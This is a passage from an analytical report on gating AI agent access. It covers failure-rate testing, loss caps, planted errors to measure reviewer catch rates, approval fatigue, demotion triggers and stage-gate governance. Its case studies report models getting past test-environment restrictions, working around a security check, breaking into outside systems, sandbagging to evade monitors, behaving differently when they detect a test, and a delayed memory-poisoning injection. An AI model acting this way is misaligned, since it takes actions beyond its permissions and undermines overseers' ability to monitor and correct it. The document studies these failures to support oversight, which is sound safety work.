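Requirements for aircraft software are stricter still. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even if engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

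Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run very quickly. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the wait would fall to 1.3 years. Agents benefit less from this exception because their tasks often take minutes and someone has to judge each result.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for t hours without failing, there is only a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. They found that the developer's past record, backup programs written by separate teams, and mathematical proofs justify more confidence, but that even combined they fall far short of the strictest requirements.

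Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, clarified that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and scores the results correctly, which more trials can't settle.

An operator can also test the steps that lead to a catastrophe instead of waiting for the catastrophe itself. Suppose an agent could cause a disaster only by completing three forbidden steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds 1% of the time. If the steps are independent, the probability of three successes in a row is one in a million, which the operator could estimate from a few thousand trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies how much testing such multi-step risks require, distinguishes agents that have to start again after a failure from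 agents that keep their progress. With the invented numbers here and 1,000 attempts, an agent that starts again has about a 0.1% chance of completing all three steps, while one that keeps its progress, for example in saved files, has a 99.7% chance. The operator can therefore estimate low rates this way only if they know how the steps depend on each other and have identified every route to the disaster.

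### Capping the loss while evidence accumulates

An operator who can't show that failures are rare enough may still be able to limit their cost. If the shop lets its agent issue 299 refunds of at most $50 each, it can lose at most 299 × $50 = $14,950, even if every refund is wrong. This limit requires software outside the model that refuses larger refunds and stops the agent after the 299th, but it doesn't depend on the failure rate, independence between trials or the customers' honesty.

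The likely cost is much lower. If 1% of the refunds are wrong, the shop loses about $150. If the agent is much worse than that, frequent audits will probably reveal a failure early, and the shop can stop the test. But the shop must not let the agent issue more than 299 refunds while waiting for the last results. If customers take a month to report a mistake and the agent issues another 1,000 refunds in the meantime, the maximum loss rises by $50,000.

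Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could face less stringent requirements early in their operational life, as long as people openly treated this as a decision about acceptable risk. A cap makes that decision easier because the shop's owner can ask whether the answer is worth risking $14,950. A large retailer might readily accept that risk, but a small shop might choose a $10 cap and risk $2,990 instead. The lower cap may exclude most of the refunds customers request.

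The cap should remain after the promotion. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended refunds would still include about five wrong ones. At $50 each, they would cost $250, which the shop can treat as an ordinary expense. A daily limit on total refunds also protects the shop if many refunds fail together.

A cap gives no such protection against a leaked file, because the agent could attach the file to the first of 299 emails. The shop could instead remove the attachment tool and let the agent choose from 20 approved replies that contain no personal details. The software would send each reply only to the address on the order. At worst, 299 customers would then receive the wrong standard reply.

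## What one stage's evidence does not cover, and when access should be withdrawn

A promotion changes at least one of the conditions in which the operator gathered the evidence for it. For example, a shop that lets its agent issue refunds without approval is relying on results from a stage in which employees approved every refund. The agent's software, tasks and attackers will also keep changing after the promotion. The operator has to work out which results still apply after each change, and when to withdraw access.

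### When reviewers stop checking

If 2% of the agent's refund proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of those, the shop observes a harm rate of 0.2%. That rate rises tenfold, to 2%, once reviewers stop checking proposals.

If a share w of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch a share c of those, the harm rate is w(1 − c) with review and w without it. Ending review therefore multiplies the harm rate by 1 / (1 − c), which is 2 if reviewers catch half of the errors and 100 if they catch 99%.

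To work out how often the agent is wrong (w), the shop has to measure the share of its errors that reviewers catch (c) as well as the share of proposals they correct (wc). When reviewers correct 1.8% of proposals, the agent is wrong 2% of the time if they catch 90% of its errors, but 6% of the time if they catch only 30%.

It can do this with planted errors. An employee writes false proposals, such as a refund for a parcel that arrived intact, and software mixes them in with the agent's real ones. Reviewers know that the shop plants errors but not when. The software blocks every planted refund even if a reviewer approves it, so no money leaves the shop. If reviewers reject 54 of 60, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 96%. Dividing the 1.8% correction rate by the two ends of that interval suggests that the agent is wrong between 1.9% and 2.3%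 of the time. (The real range is somewhat wider, because the 1.8% is also an estimate.)

The shop could instead recheck refunds that reviewers had approved, but with a harm rate of 0.2%, it would have to recheck about 1,500 to find three errors.

### Making planted errors realistic

The estimate is right only if reviewers catch real errors about as often as planted ones. Tests of AI systems that review scientific papers provide some evidence on this. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that almost every system it tested caught more errors, on average, the more blatant they were.

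A shop that plants only blatant errors would therefore probably overestimate how well its reviewers catch mistakes. It could model the planted errors on mistakes the agent made in replay and shadow mode, vary how subtle they are, and include omissions, such as a proposal that leaves out an earlier refund on the same order. Its estimate would still be uncertain. Litvak points out that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, and the shop can't plant a kind of error that nobody there has thought of.

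The frequency of planted errors matters too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed financial drafts, some of which contained one wrong figure, and could look up figures in the company's statements. When the researchers truthfully told the model that 2% of drafts contained an error, it looked up nothing in three out of four cases. It checked more as the stated rate rose. The paper states that this is not direct evidence about people. But if people respond in a similar way, planting an error in every fifth proposal would make reviewers more alert than they normally are. Planting one in every 100 would affect their alertness less, but the shop would need about 6,000 proposals to plant 60 errors.

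In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions. Trained employees who check refunds for a living may do much better. But 39% of the proposed actions overreached, and a reviewer has less reason to be suspicious when only one in 50 does.

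### Tired reviewers and fading skills

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks its reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about 500. By the 300th harmless request, the second system's reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so asking about more actions can make the agent less safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have identified this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

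Asking less often isn't enough. Yan let another group set a standing rule (always allow, always ask or never allow) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. These participants averaged 10.9 requests instead of 18, yet 60% of overreaching actions went ahead. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the overreaching actions the software asked about. Eighteen requests are too few to test for fatigue, and Yan's groups differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't refute the idea of a limited budget of attention. But it suggests that people also approve unwanted actions for other reasons.

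Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time, because people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to supervise it. They recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. The same reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors in June than in January, even if the agent and the number of proposals haven't changed. The shop should therefore keep planting errors to measure the catch rate for as long as it relies on review.

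### Longer tasks

Suppose each of an agent's actions has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake. A refund that takes ten actions then has about a 1% chance of containing at least one mistake. For a task of 200 actions, such as reordering stock from 30 suppliers, the chance is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

An operator who had measured only the share of refunds that went wrong would badly underestimate the risk of the longer task. Counting mistakes per action gives a better forecast, but only if actions late in a run are as reliable as early ones. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions in long runs, until it trained one to do better. If the chance of a mistake doubled after the hundredth action, the 18% would become 26%. An agent that noticed and repaired its own mistakes would do better than the formula predicts. The operator can test the forecast by running tasks of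 25, 50 and 100 actions and recording where in each run the mistakes occur.

Longer use also gives old inputs more time to cause trouble. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack in which an assistant reads a document with hidden instructions and does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers those instructions, the assistant alters its memory, and the attacker starts to receive updates to the user's schedule. An operator who clears the agent's memory after each test would miss this failure. If an agent has lasting memory, the stage should run long enough for something it read in the first week to affect what it does in the last week.

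### Attackers who adapt

Attackers also have more reason to target an agent after it is promoted. A thief gains nothing by attacking an agent in shadow mode, so a month without attacks at that stage is poor evidence that none will come once the agent has access to the shop's money.

An attacker who can try repeatedly has a higher chance of succeeding at least once than the success rate per attack. If one malicious email in 1,000 works and the emails succeed independently, an attacker who sends 3,000 has a 95% chance of at least one success. The operator can lower that chance by limiting how many messages the agent accepts from a single sender, although an attacker may use many addresses. Test results also go out of date as attackers learn, so the operator should set an expiry date for them and commission tests with new attacks before that date.

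Attackers may also target the reviewer. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them a harmless summary of a harmful action. Some planted errors should imitate the second kind of attack by pairing a reassuring summary with a wrong refund.

### Models that detect a test

A test can also mislead if details such as invented company names or an inbox with only six emails reveal that it is a test. The agent may then behave differently from how it would in real use, with or without anything like an intention to deceive. Suppose an agent makes no errors in the 80% of test cases that it recognises as tests, and errs in 5% of the others. The test will show an error rate of 1%, but the rate in real use, where nothing looks like a test, will be 5%. Running more trials of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise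 without bringing it closer to 5%.

More realistic cases make a test harder for the agent to recognise. Shadow mode uses real inputs, and GitHub's preview should be especially hard to recognise because the agent receives the same acknowledgement whether or not its write later takes effect. The operator can also compare the agent's behaviour across stages, such as how often it asks for permission or tries a blocked action. A sudden change when actions become real would be a reason to pause and investigate, although a difference in the tasks could also explain it.

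### Several agents at once

Operators who are happy with one agent often deploy more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can then produce more work than people can review, and that this can happen unnoticed long before a particular failure gets past review.

Suppose an employee can carefully check 100 proposals a day and catches 90% of the wrong ones. An agent that makes 100 proposals a day, 2% of them wrong, causes one uncaught error every five days. Ten such agents make 1,000 proposals a day, 20 of them wrong. If the employee still checks 100 and approves the other 900 unread, about 18 errors a day get through. Using ten times as many agents leads to 91 times as many uncaught errors, even though a person still approves every action.

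Agents can also affect each other's work. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* quotes Hayete Gallot, Microsoft's head of security, who expects agents to collude to reach their objectives even if no attacker has compromised them. Microsoft sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in this warning. Agents can cause harm without colluding, too. If a refund agent wrongly records a kettle as returned, a stock agent may list it for sale and a purchasing agent may cancel the order for a replacement, both acting correctly on the records they have. Testing ten agents one at a time covers none of the 45 pairs they form.

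### New model versions and new tools

When the model changes, the operator has a different agent, even if its name and tools stay the same. Zhao and colleagues apply evidence only to the component that somebody evaluated. For example, if a diagnosis tool has been tested only on old data, a record of live use for the software that collects its data doesn't count as a record for the tool. By the same reasoning, the shop's tests of its refund tool still apply when it switches to a new model, but the old model's error rate doesn't.

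The following table applies this reasoning to the changes so far:

| Change | Results that still apply | Results the operator needs again |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ends | Error rate of the proposals, if scored before correction | How soon staff notice errors without a reviewer |
| Tasks get longer | Write tests of each tool | Mistakes late in a run, effects of old inputs |
| More agents share the records | Each agent's results when working alone | Interactions, catch rate at the new volume |
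| The model changes | Write tests, repair drills | Quality of decisions, resistance to attack |
| The agent gets a new tool | Write tests of the old tools | Attacks that use the new tool, choice between tools |

A new model should therefore return to an earlier stage, though it may pass through quickly. The shop can run its stored past cases on the new version within a day and then compare the two versions in shadow mode. If a supplier can replace the model without notice, the operator should ask for a fixed version. Otherwise, the operator may learn of the change only when errors increase.

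### The Digital Apprentice rule

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a rule that specifies when an agent moves up and when it moves down. They set access separately for each skill, in four tiers. An agent first only observes, then drafts in isolation while a person reviews everything, then proposes outputs that take effect once a person approves them, and finally acts alone under monitoring. Moving from observation to drafting requires only a person's authorisation. After that, the software divides the agent's work on a skill into windows of N outputs and calculates the share that a person had to correct in each. An agent moves up if all of these conditions hold:

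- the correction rate in the latest window is lower than it was three windows earlier
- the correction rate is at or below a fixed limit
- if the operator has a validated way to score quality, a set share of the outputs reach a set score
- a person has recorded their authorisation

Suppose the limit is 4% and the correction rates in successive windows are 9%, 6%, 3% and 1%. The agent meets the first two conditions, and with good quality scores and a person's authorisation it would be promoted. The software demotes the agent automatically if its correction rate exceeds a separate limit or its inputs become too unfamiliar. To be promoted after that, the agent has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

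The requirement that the correction rate fall is odd, because an agent that needed no corrections from the start could never meet it, while one that never improved would meet it by luck in nearly half of all comparisons. The fixed limit is more useful, but Weber and Taneja don't give a value for it or for N. With 50 outputs per window, even a window without corrections is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%, so an operator would also need to set a minimum number of outputs.

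Weber and Taneja acknowledge a more serious weakness. A low correction rate can mean that the agent is competent, or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. The rates in the example could come from an agent that is improving, or from one that is wrong 10% of the time throughout while its reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 60%, 30% and then 10%.

Their remedy is to monitor reviewers' engagement and periodically plant errors. But the promotion formula has no condition about reviewers, so an operator could follow it exactly and still promote the agent in the example. The shop could require a minimum catch rate in the same window. It could also divide each correction rate by the catch rate, which here gives 10% every time and shows that the agent hasn't improved.

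The same weakness affects demotion. In the highest tier, a person steps in only when something unusual comes up, so the correction rate may fall simply because fewer people are looking. Automatic demotion can work there only if somebody audits a random sample of the agent's actions.

Weber and Taneja's pilot barely tests any of this. In each part, one AI model answered 40 to 60 prompts and another scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.717 when the first model could only look up source material, and 0.957 when it also had structured guidance on a professional's methods. On unfamiliar topics the average fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. Weber and Taneja give no confidence intervals, and the scores are for answers that no person had yet checked. They also report no correction rates, promotions or demotions. They present the pilot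 as an illustration of how the system measures quality and switches methods.

The average score fell by only 0.027, but the score for giving a clear and realistic next step fell to 0.770. A demotion rule based on the average could easily have missed that drop.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI has described withdrawing and later restoring access for a long-task model that it was using internally in 2026. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying.

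In one internal test, OpenAI told a model to post its results only in the company's chat system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on required publication. The model got past the restrictions on its test environment and published the results. OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but others had already seen the idea and used it in their own entries. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that blocked it. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long run can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

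In the first case, a new model also invalidated old evidence. The test environment had a weakness all along, but earlier models gave up before finding it. Their clean record was therefore due as much to giving up early as to how well OpenAI had sealed the environment.

OpenAI paused access, built tests from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to keep following instructions through long runs. It added a monitor that examines the whole run instead of single actions, and can pause the work and alert the user. It also gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done.

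To evaluate the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, in July, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since then.

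The replay was a sensible minimum, since safeguards that don't stop the known failures are unlikely to stop new ones. But OpenAI warns in a footnote that the model doesn't necessarily attempt the same unwanted action each time, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. Runs where the model behaves well don't test whether the monitor catches unwanted actions. Suppose an operator replays 20 cases, the model misbehaves in ten, and the monitor catches all ten. By the formula for clean records, the monitor could still be missing up to 26% of such actions. Replaying each case many times would provide more attempts, but still from the same 20 situations.

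OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or the catch rate, and it judged the severity of the misses itself. It had also already noticed these cases, and it had designed the changes in response to such incidents. Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that replay in general offers realistic cases but has the benefit of hindsight. The result therefore supports the claim that the new safeguards work better on known kinds of failure, but it doesn't show how often they would catch a new kind.

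That was enough to justify restoring limited internal use with continued monitoring, as OpenAI did next, but it would not have been enough for a public release. OpenAI has also been adjusting the safeguards, which were deliberately cautious at first, to interrupt users less often. Any adjustment could let through an action that the tested version would have caught, so it would make sense to repeat the replay after each one.

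OpenAI credits the limited, monitored use in the original stage with revealing failures that its tests had missed, and that seems right. But the stage was meant to be internal, and it had a public effect that OpenAI couldn't fully reverse. The damage was small mainly because the model had published a benchmark result rather than something confidential.

### When to withdraw access

An operator should write down the triggers for demotion before a promotion takes effect. For the shop's refund agent, they might be:

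| Trigger | Immediate response | Question to answer before access returns |
|---|---|---|
| One severe failure, such as a refund to a stranger's account | Stop all refunds by the agent | What allowed it, and does the fix work on new variants? |
| Three wrong refunds in the last 100 audited | Return to approval for each refund | Is the error rate below the original threshold again? |
| A new model version or tool | Return to the last stage whose results still apply | Do the results that lapsed hold for the new version? |
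| Missing logs, or a week without audits | Return to approval for each refund | What did the agent do in the meantime? |
| The expiry date of the promotion | Return to approval for each refund | Do recent audits and attack tests still support it? |

Only the first two triggers require the agent to have done anything wrong. In the other three cases, the promotion lapses because the evidence no longer applies to the agent in use or the shop can no longer see what the agent is doing.

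An expiry date is useful because people tend to forget permissions that cause no trouble. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* reports that Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report warns of agents accumulating access "that's rarely revoked", and recommends time limits. With a time limit, an agent loses its access unless someone renews it.

A limit of three errors in 100 is a compromise between catching an agent that has become worse and demoting a good one by chance. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would reach the limit in about 1.4% of samples, while one whose rate had risen to 5% would reach it in 88%. A limit of two would catch 96% of the bad cases but would demote the good agent in 9% of samples. Weber and Taneja use a rate instead of single errors so that ordinary variation doesn't move an agent up and down. A single severe failure, though, should be enough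 to demote the agent.

### Why demotion can be automatic

Demoting an agent requires less evidence than promoting it because a mistaken demotion does less harm. Suppose that putting the refund agent back under approval costs $200 a day in staff time, and that a real fault could cost $2,000 a day, the agent's daily cap. If demotion prevents that loss, it is worth the cost whenever the chance of a real fault is above 10%. A promotion might require 95% confidence that the error rate is below the threshold. Software can therefore demote an agent on suspicion, and people can investigate afterwards.

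The same isn't true of promotion. Software that could raise an agent's access would attract attackers, and a measurement fault could suddenly widen access. Deciding whether the evidence covers the next stage's conditions also takes judgement, which is a good reason to require a named person's recorded authorisation, as Weber and Taneja do.

Automatic demotion can also cause problems. If the software stops a purchasing agent after it has cancelled an order but before it has placed the replacement, the shop may run out of stock. The operator should decide in advance where each task can safely stop and who takes over unfinished ones. An attacker might also set off alarms deliberately to disable the agent. That would be a nuisance for a shop, but it could be dangerous for a hospital that relied on an agent to schedule urgent treatment. Where an interruption could be dangerous, the operator needs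 enough staff to do the work without the agent.

### Blocking writes while reading continues

An agent can lose some of its access and keep running. On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced controls that change an agent's permissions during a task. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026), the system continuously assesses an agent's risk from factors such as its configuration, the resources it can reach and signs that it is departing from its task. As the risk rises, the system can block writing but allow reading, restrict the agent's network connections, shorten how long its access lasts or require a person's approval. At the highest risk levels, it can isolate or stop the agent.

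An agent that processes expense claims might read a document containing suspicious instructions and then attempt something unrelated to its job. The system could remove the agent's permission to approve expenses but let it continue reviewing them. Employees would keep their own access because the agent has a separate identity. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* quotes Microsoft's Nadim Abdo, who argues that such controls must sit outside the model, where it can't bypass them.

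Blocking writes in effect moves the agent back to shadow mode. The shop's staff can still use its drafts, and the operator can use its proposals as evidence of whether the problem continues. Because the operator can act on a warning without stopping useful work, people should be more willing to set sensitive triggers.

If the danger is a leak, however, the operator also has to cut off outgoing requests, as in any shadow mode. If the agent has read a planted instruction, that instruction may also stay in its memory after the software removes its write access. The press reports on Microsoft's announcement describe what the controls can do but don't give figures for how often the risk assessment misses a real problem or raises a false alarm. An operator should measure both rates before relying on the assessment, for example by planting suspicious documents in a test copy of the system.

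### What must be answered before access returns

The operator first needs to know what went wrong. Weber and Taneja distinguish between the agent getting worse and a change in the professional's methods or the scoring criteria. If the shop has introduced a new returns policy, a rise in corrections may mean the agent is still following the old one, and the remedy is to update its instructions. If an attacker caused the failure, new instructions alone probably won't be enough.

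Next, the operator should rerun the case that failed many times with the fix in place, along with new variants written by somebody who didn't design the fix. It should also check that the fix hasn't made the agent's other work worse. Trials run before the fix tested an earlier version of the agent, so the count starts again for every result the fix could have affected. A change to how the agent reads the returns policy would restart the count of wrong refunds, but earlier tests of whether the refund tool pays the right card would still count.

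If the alarm turns out to be false, access can return as soon as the responsible person has recorded the reason. Several false alarms in a month suggest that the trigger needs changing.

The reviewers need checking as well. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that people lose their skills as automation takes over, and so are least prepared when they have to step in. If the shop ended approval a year ago, the employees who take over again may not have checked a refund for months. The shop shouldn't assume that they still catch 90% of errors. It can plant errors in the first week to measure how many they catch, and lower the cap on refunds until it knows.

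## What allows a gate to say no

A shop can write a precise question, run enough trials to answer it, and still promote an agent that missed the threshold because the owner has already announced the launch. A stage gate protects customers only if the people in charge of it can refuse to promote an agent, and do so when the evidence is bad. Companies had trouble with this long before AI agents, and researchers have studied why managers find it hard to stop a failing product.

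### Why failing projects continue

Robert Cooper, a management researcher, described an influential system of gates in his 1990 article *Stage-Gate Systems*. A company divides the development of a new product into stages, with a decision, or gate, between them. At each gate, the project team submits deliverables agreed in advance, and senior managers judge them against two kinds of criteria. Missing one "must-meet" criterion is enough to stop a project, but strength on one "should-meet" criterion can offset weakness on another. The managers then continue the project, stop it, pause it or send it back for more work. Cooper later complained that managers at many companies reviewed every project but rarely stopped one.

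In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, 240 business students played an executive choosing which of two company divisions would get extra research money. Some made the first choice themselves, while others inherited it from a predecessor. When the chosen division did badly, students who had picked it gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, compared with about $9 million from those who had inherited the choice.

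In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), Boulding, Morgan and Staelin asked managers what to do about a new product that was failing. Managers were more willing to drop it when a stopping rule had been fixed in advance, or when the decision went to someone who hadn't been responsible for the launch.

These were exercises about invented companies, so they don't show how strong the effect is inside an AI company. But both remedies take little effort, and an operator can apply them to an agent without knowing the size of the effect.

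### Six conditions for a meaningful gate

A gate that can refuse an agent needs at least six things, illustrated here for the step in which the shop's agent would begin issuing refunds without approval:

| Condition | Failure it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed beforehand | The team relaxes the standard after seeing the results | The shop signs off the threshold before the first trial |
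| A real chance of failing | The test is so easy that a bad agent passes | A version with a known fault fails the test |
| No widening while the question is open | A launch date or a shortage of data counts as a yes | Employees keep approving refunds until the results are in |
| A decision-maker who doesn't depend on the launch | The person who promised the launch judges it | The head of accounts decides |
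| A written record | People forget, or later improve, their reasons | One page gives the question, results, decision and any dissent |
| Technical enforcement of the limit | Somebody widens access despite a refusal | Payment software rejects refunds that nobody has approved |

It can be hard to tell from a test's description whether it has a real chance of failing an agent. Suppose the shop wants an error rate below 1% and promotes any agent that makes at most two errors in 20 refunds. An agent that gets 5% of refunds wrong would pass 92% of the time. Even if the shop fixed this rule in advance and applied it honestly, the gate would stop very few agents. The shop can check the test by running a deliberately faulty version of the agent through it, such as one that follows last year's returns policy. If the faulty version passes, the shop needs a harder test. A gate that has never stopped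 an agent isn't necessarily weak, though, since earlier stages may have removed the poor ones.

Independence is a matter of degree. Everybody in a small shop benefits if the agent works, but the head of accounts, who will have to explain any missing money, is still a better judge than the manager who bought the agent. If the owner overrules the decision, the record should include the original decision and the owner's reasons.

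### OpenAI's reviews between research, internal use and release

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI tightened its requirements after models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

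During research, OpenAI's model works in isolation from the internet. In internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model gets around security restrictions, how easily monitors can follow its actions, and how it behaves in replays of recorded coding work. External release requires further tests, including automated attacks and, for the most capable models, testing by outsiders. Staff also review the alerts that monitors raised during internal use.

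It is fairly clear what these reviews cover, but not what counts as passing. OpenAI says it may halt training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. 日本時事新聞 gives no figure for that standard at any of the three stages.

The company's internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, oversees them. In July, the Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to end its leaders' power to override the advisory group, and had asked it to assess the risks of broad internal use beforehand. OpenAI has at least partly met the second request. For Astra, its most capable release at the time, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which means staff cannot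 start using a model until it passes. The press accounts of the November document don't mention an end to the override.

The board committee seems better placed to refuse. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit, writes that the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice and had asked for more information many other times. This is good evidence that people outside the company's management can delay a launch and have done so.

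In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI eventually wants a full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power, though it doubts that AI developers can match their rigour yet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI accepts that this process will slow its releases.

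The clearest progress is in technical enforcement. A system called Control Room stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to build a stop function into their programs. If Control Room fails, the models' output also stops.

Being able to stop a model quickly helps only if someone promptly decides to do it. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. If people spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time. OpenAI's current design stops the work automatically when monitors detect internet access. After the incident,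 the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and added two independent layers of blocking.

### GPT-6 Astra and the right calibration

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an unusually specific threshold for GPT-6 Astra's abilities. Under the company's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish when given only a broad goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

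OpenAI can still release a model that reaches the level, but it must strengthen the safeguards until they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI published test results but not what would count as sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but outsiders can't tell whether a refusal rate of 80% would have delayed the launch.

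OpenAI found that monitors had more difficulty detecting Astra's intentions from its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected. OpenAI released Astra anyway, noting that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer restrictions overall. That may have been the right decision, but OpenAI seems to have treated ease of monitoring as what Cooper calls a should-meet criterion, which better behaviour could offset. Its published summary gives no point at which a model would be too hard to monitor to release.

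OpenAI planned to release Astra's strongest cyber functions more narrowly, first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the first group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" to help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse.

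OpenAI needed to know how often the safeguards blocked legitimate defensive work and how well they prevented misuse. It could learn the first from trusted testers. As in the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, those testers could reveal little about misuse, so people had to attack the safeguards on purpose to test that. OpenAI gave no target for either question. It also had a commercial interest in the launch it was judging, since Forlini reports that it saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

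OpenAI did hold parts of Astra back for several weeks. It said it had paused work after the Hugging Face incident and then taken extra time to make sure the launch was safe.

### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI withheld

Later the same month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

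The question in this case was whether the model does only what it has permission to do, and the evidence came from OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI is not known to have published a threshold or named the person who decided. Even so, this is the strongest of the company's cases, because it had planned a release and gave it up because of a test result. In November the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to such decisions when calling for stricter rules, according to Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. A company may gain some goodwill from a refusal, but it loses sales while the model stays unreleased.

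One refusal doesn't show where the limit is, because GPT-6.1 Astra may have missed it by a little or a lot. When OpenAI tested a later model, GPT-6.2, it again asked the question that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the system cards for GPT-6.2, which report test results, cover whether agents bypass explicit refusals, attack systems outside their task or exceed their permissions.

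The same article describes why it is hard to set a pass mark for such tests. Models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use. Like the scores from the open-loop driving tests, these scores can rank versions but don't show whether any of them is good enough.

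### Meta's Muse agent

Meta's Muse is an agent that can send emails, make payments and book travel through the apps a user connects. The Business Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* reports that Meta postponed its release in April 2026 to make it more secure, and launched it in the United States on 8 September. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, said the extra work had let the company "hit the minimum bar we needed to". He added that nobody could promise there would never be a mistake.

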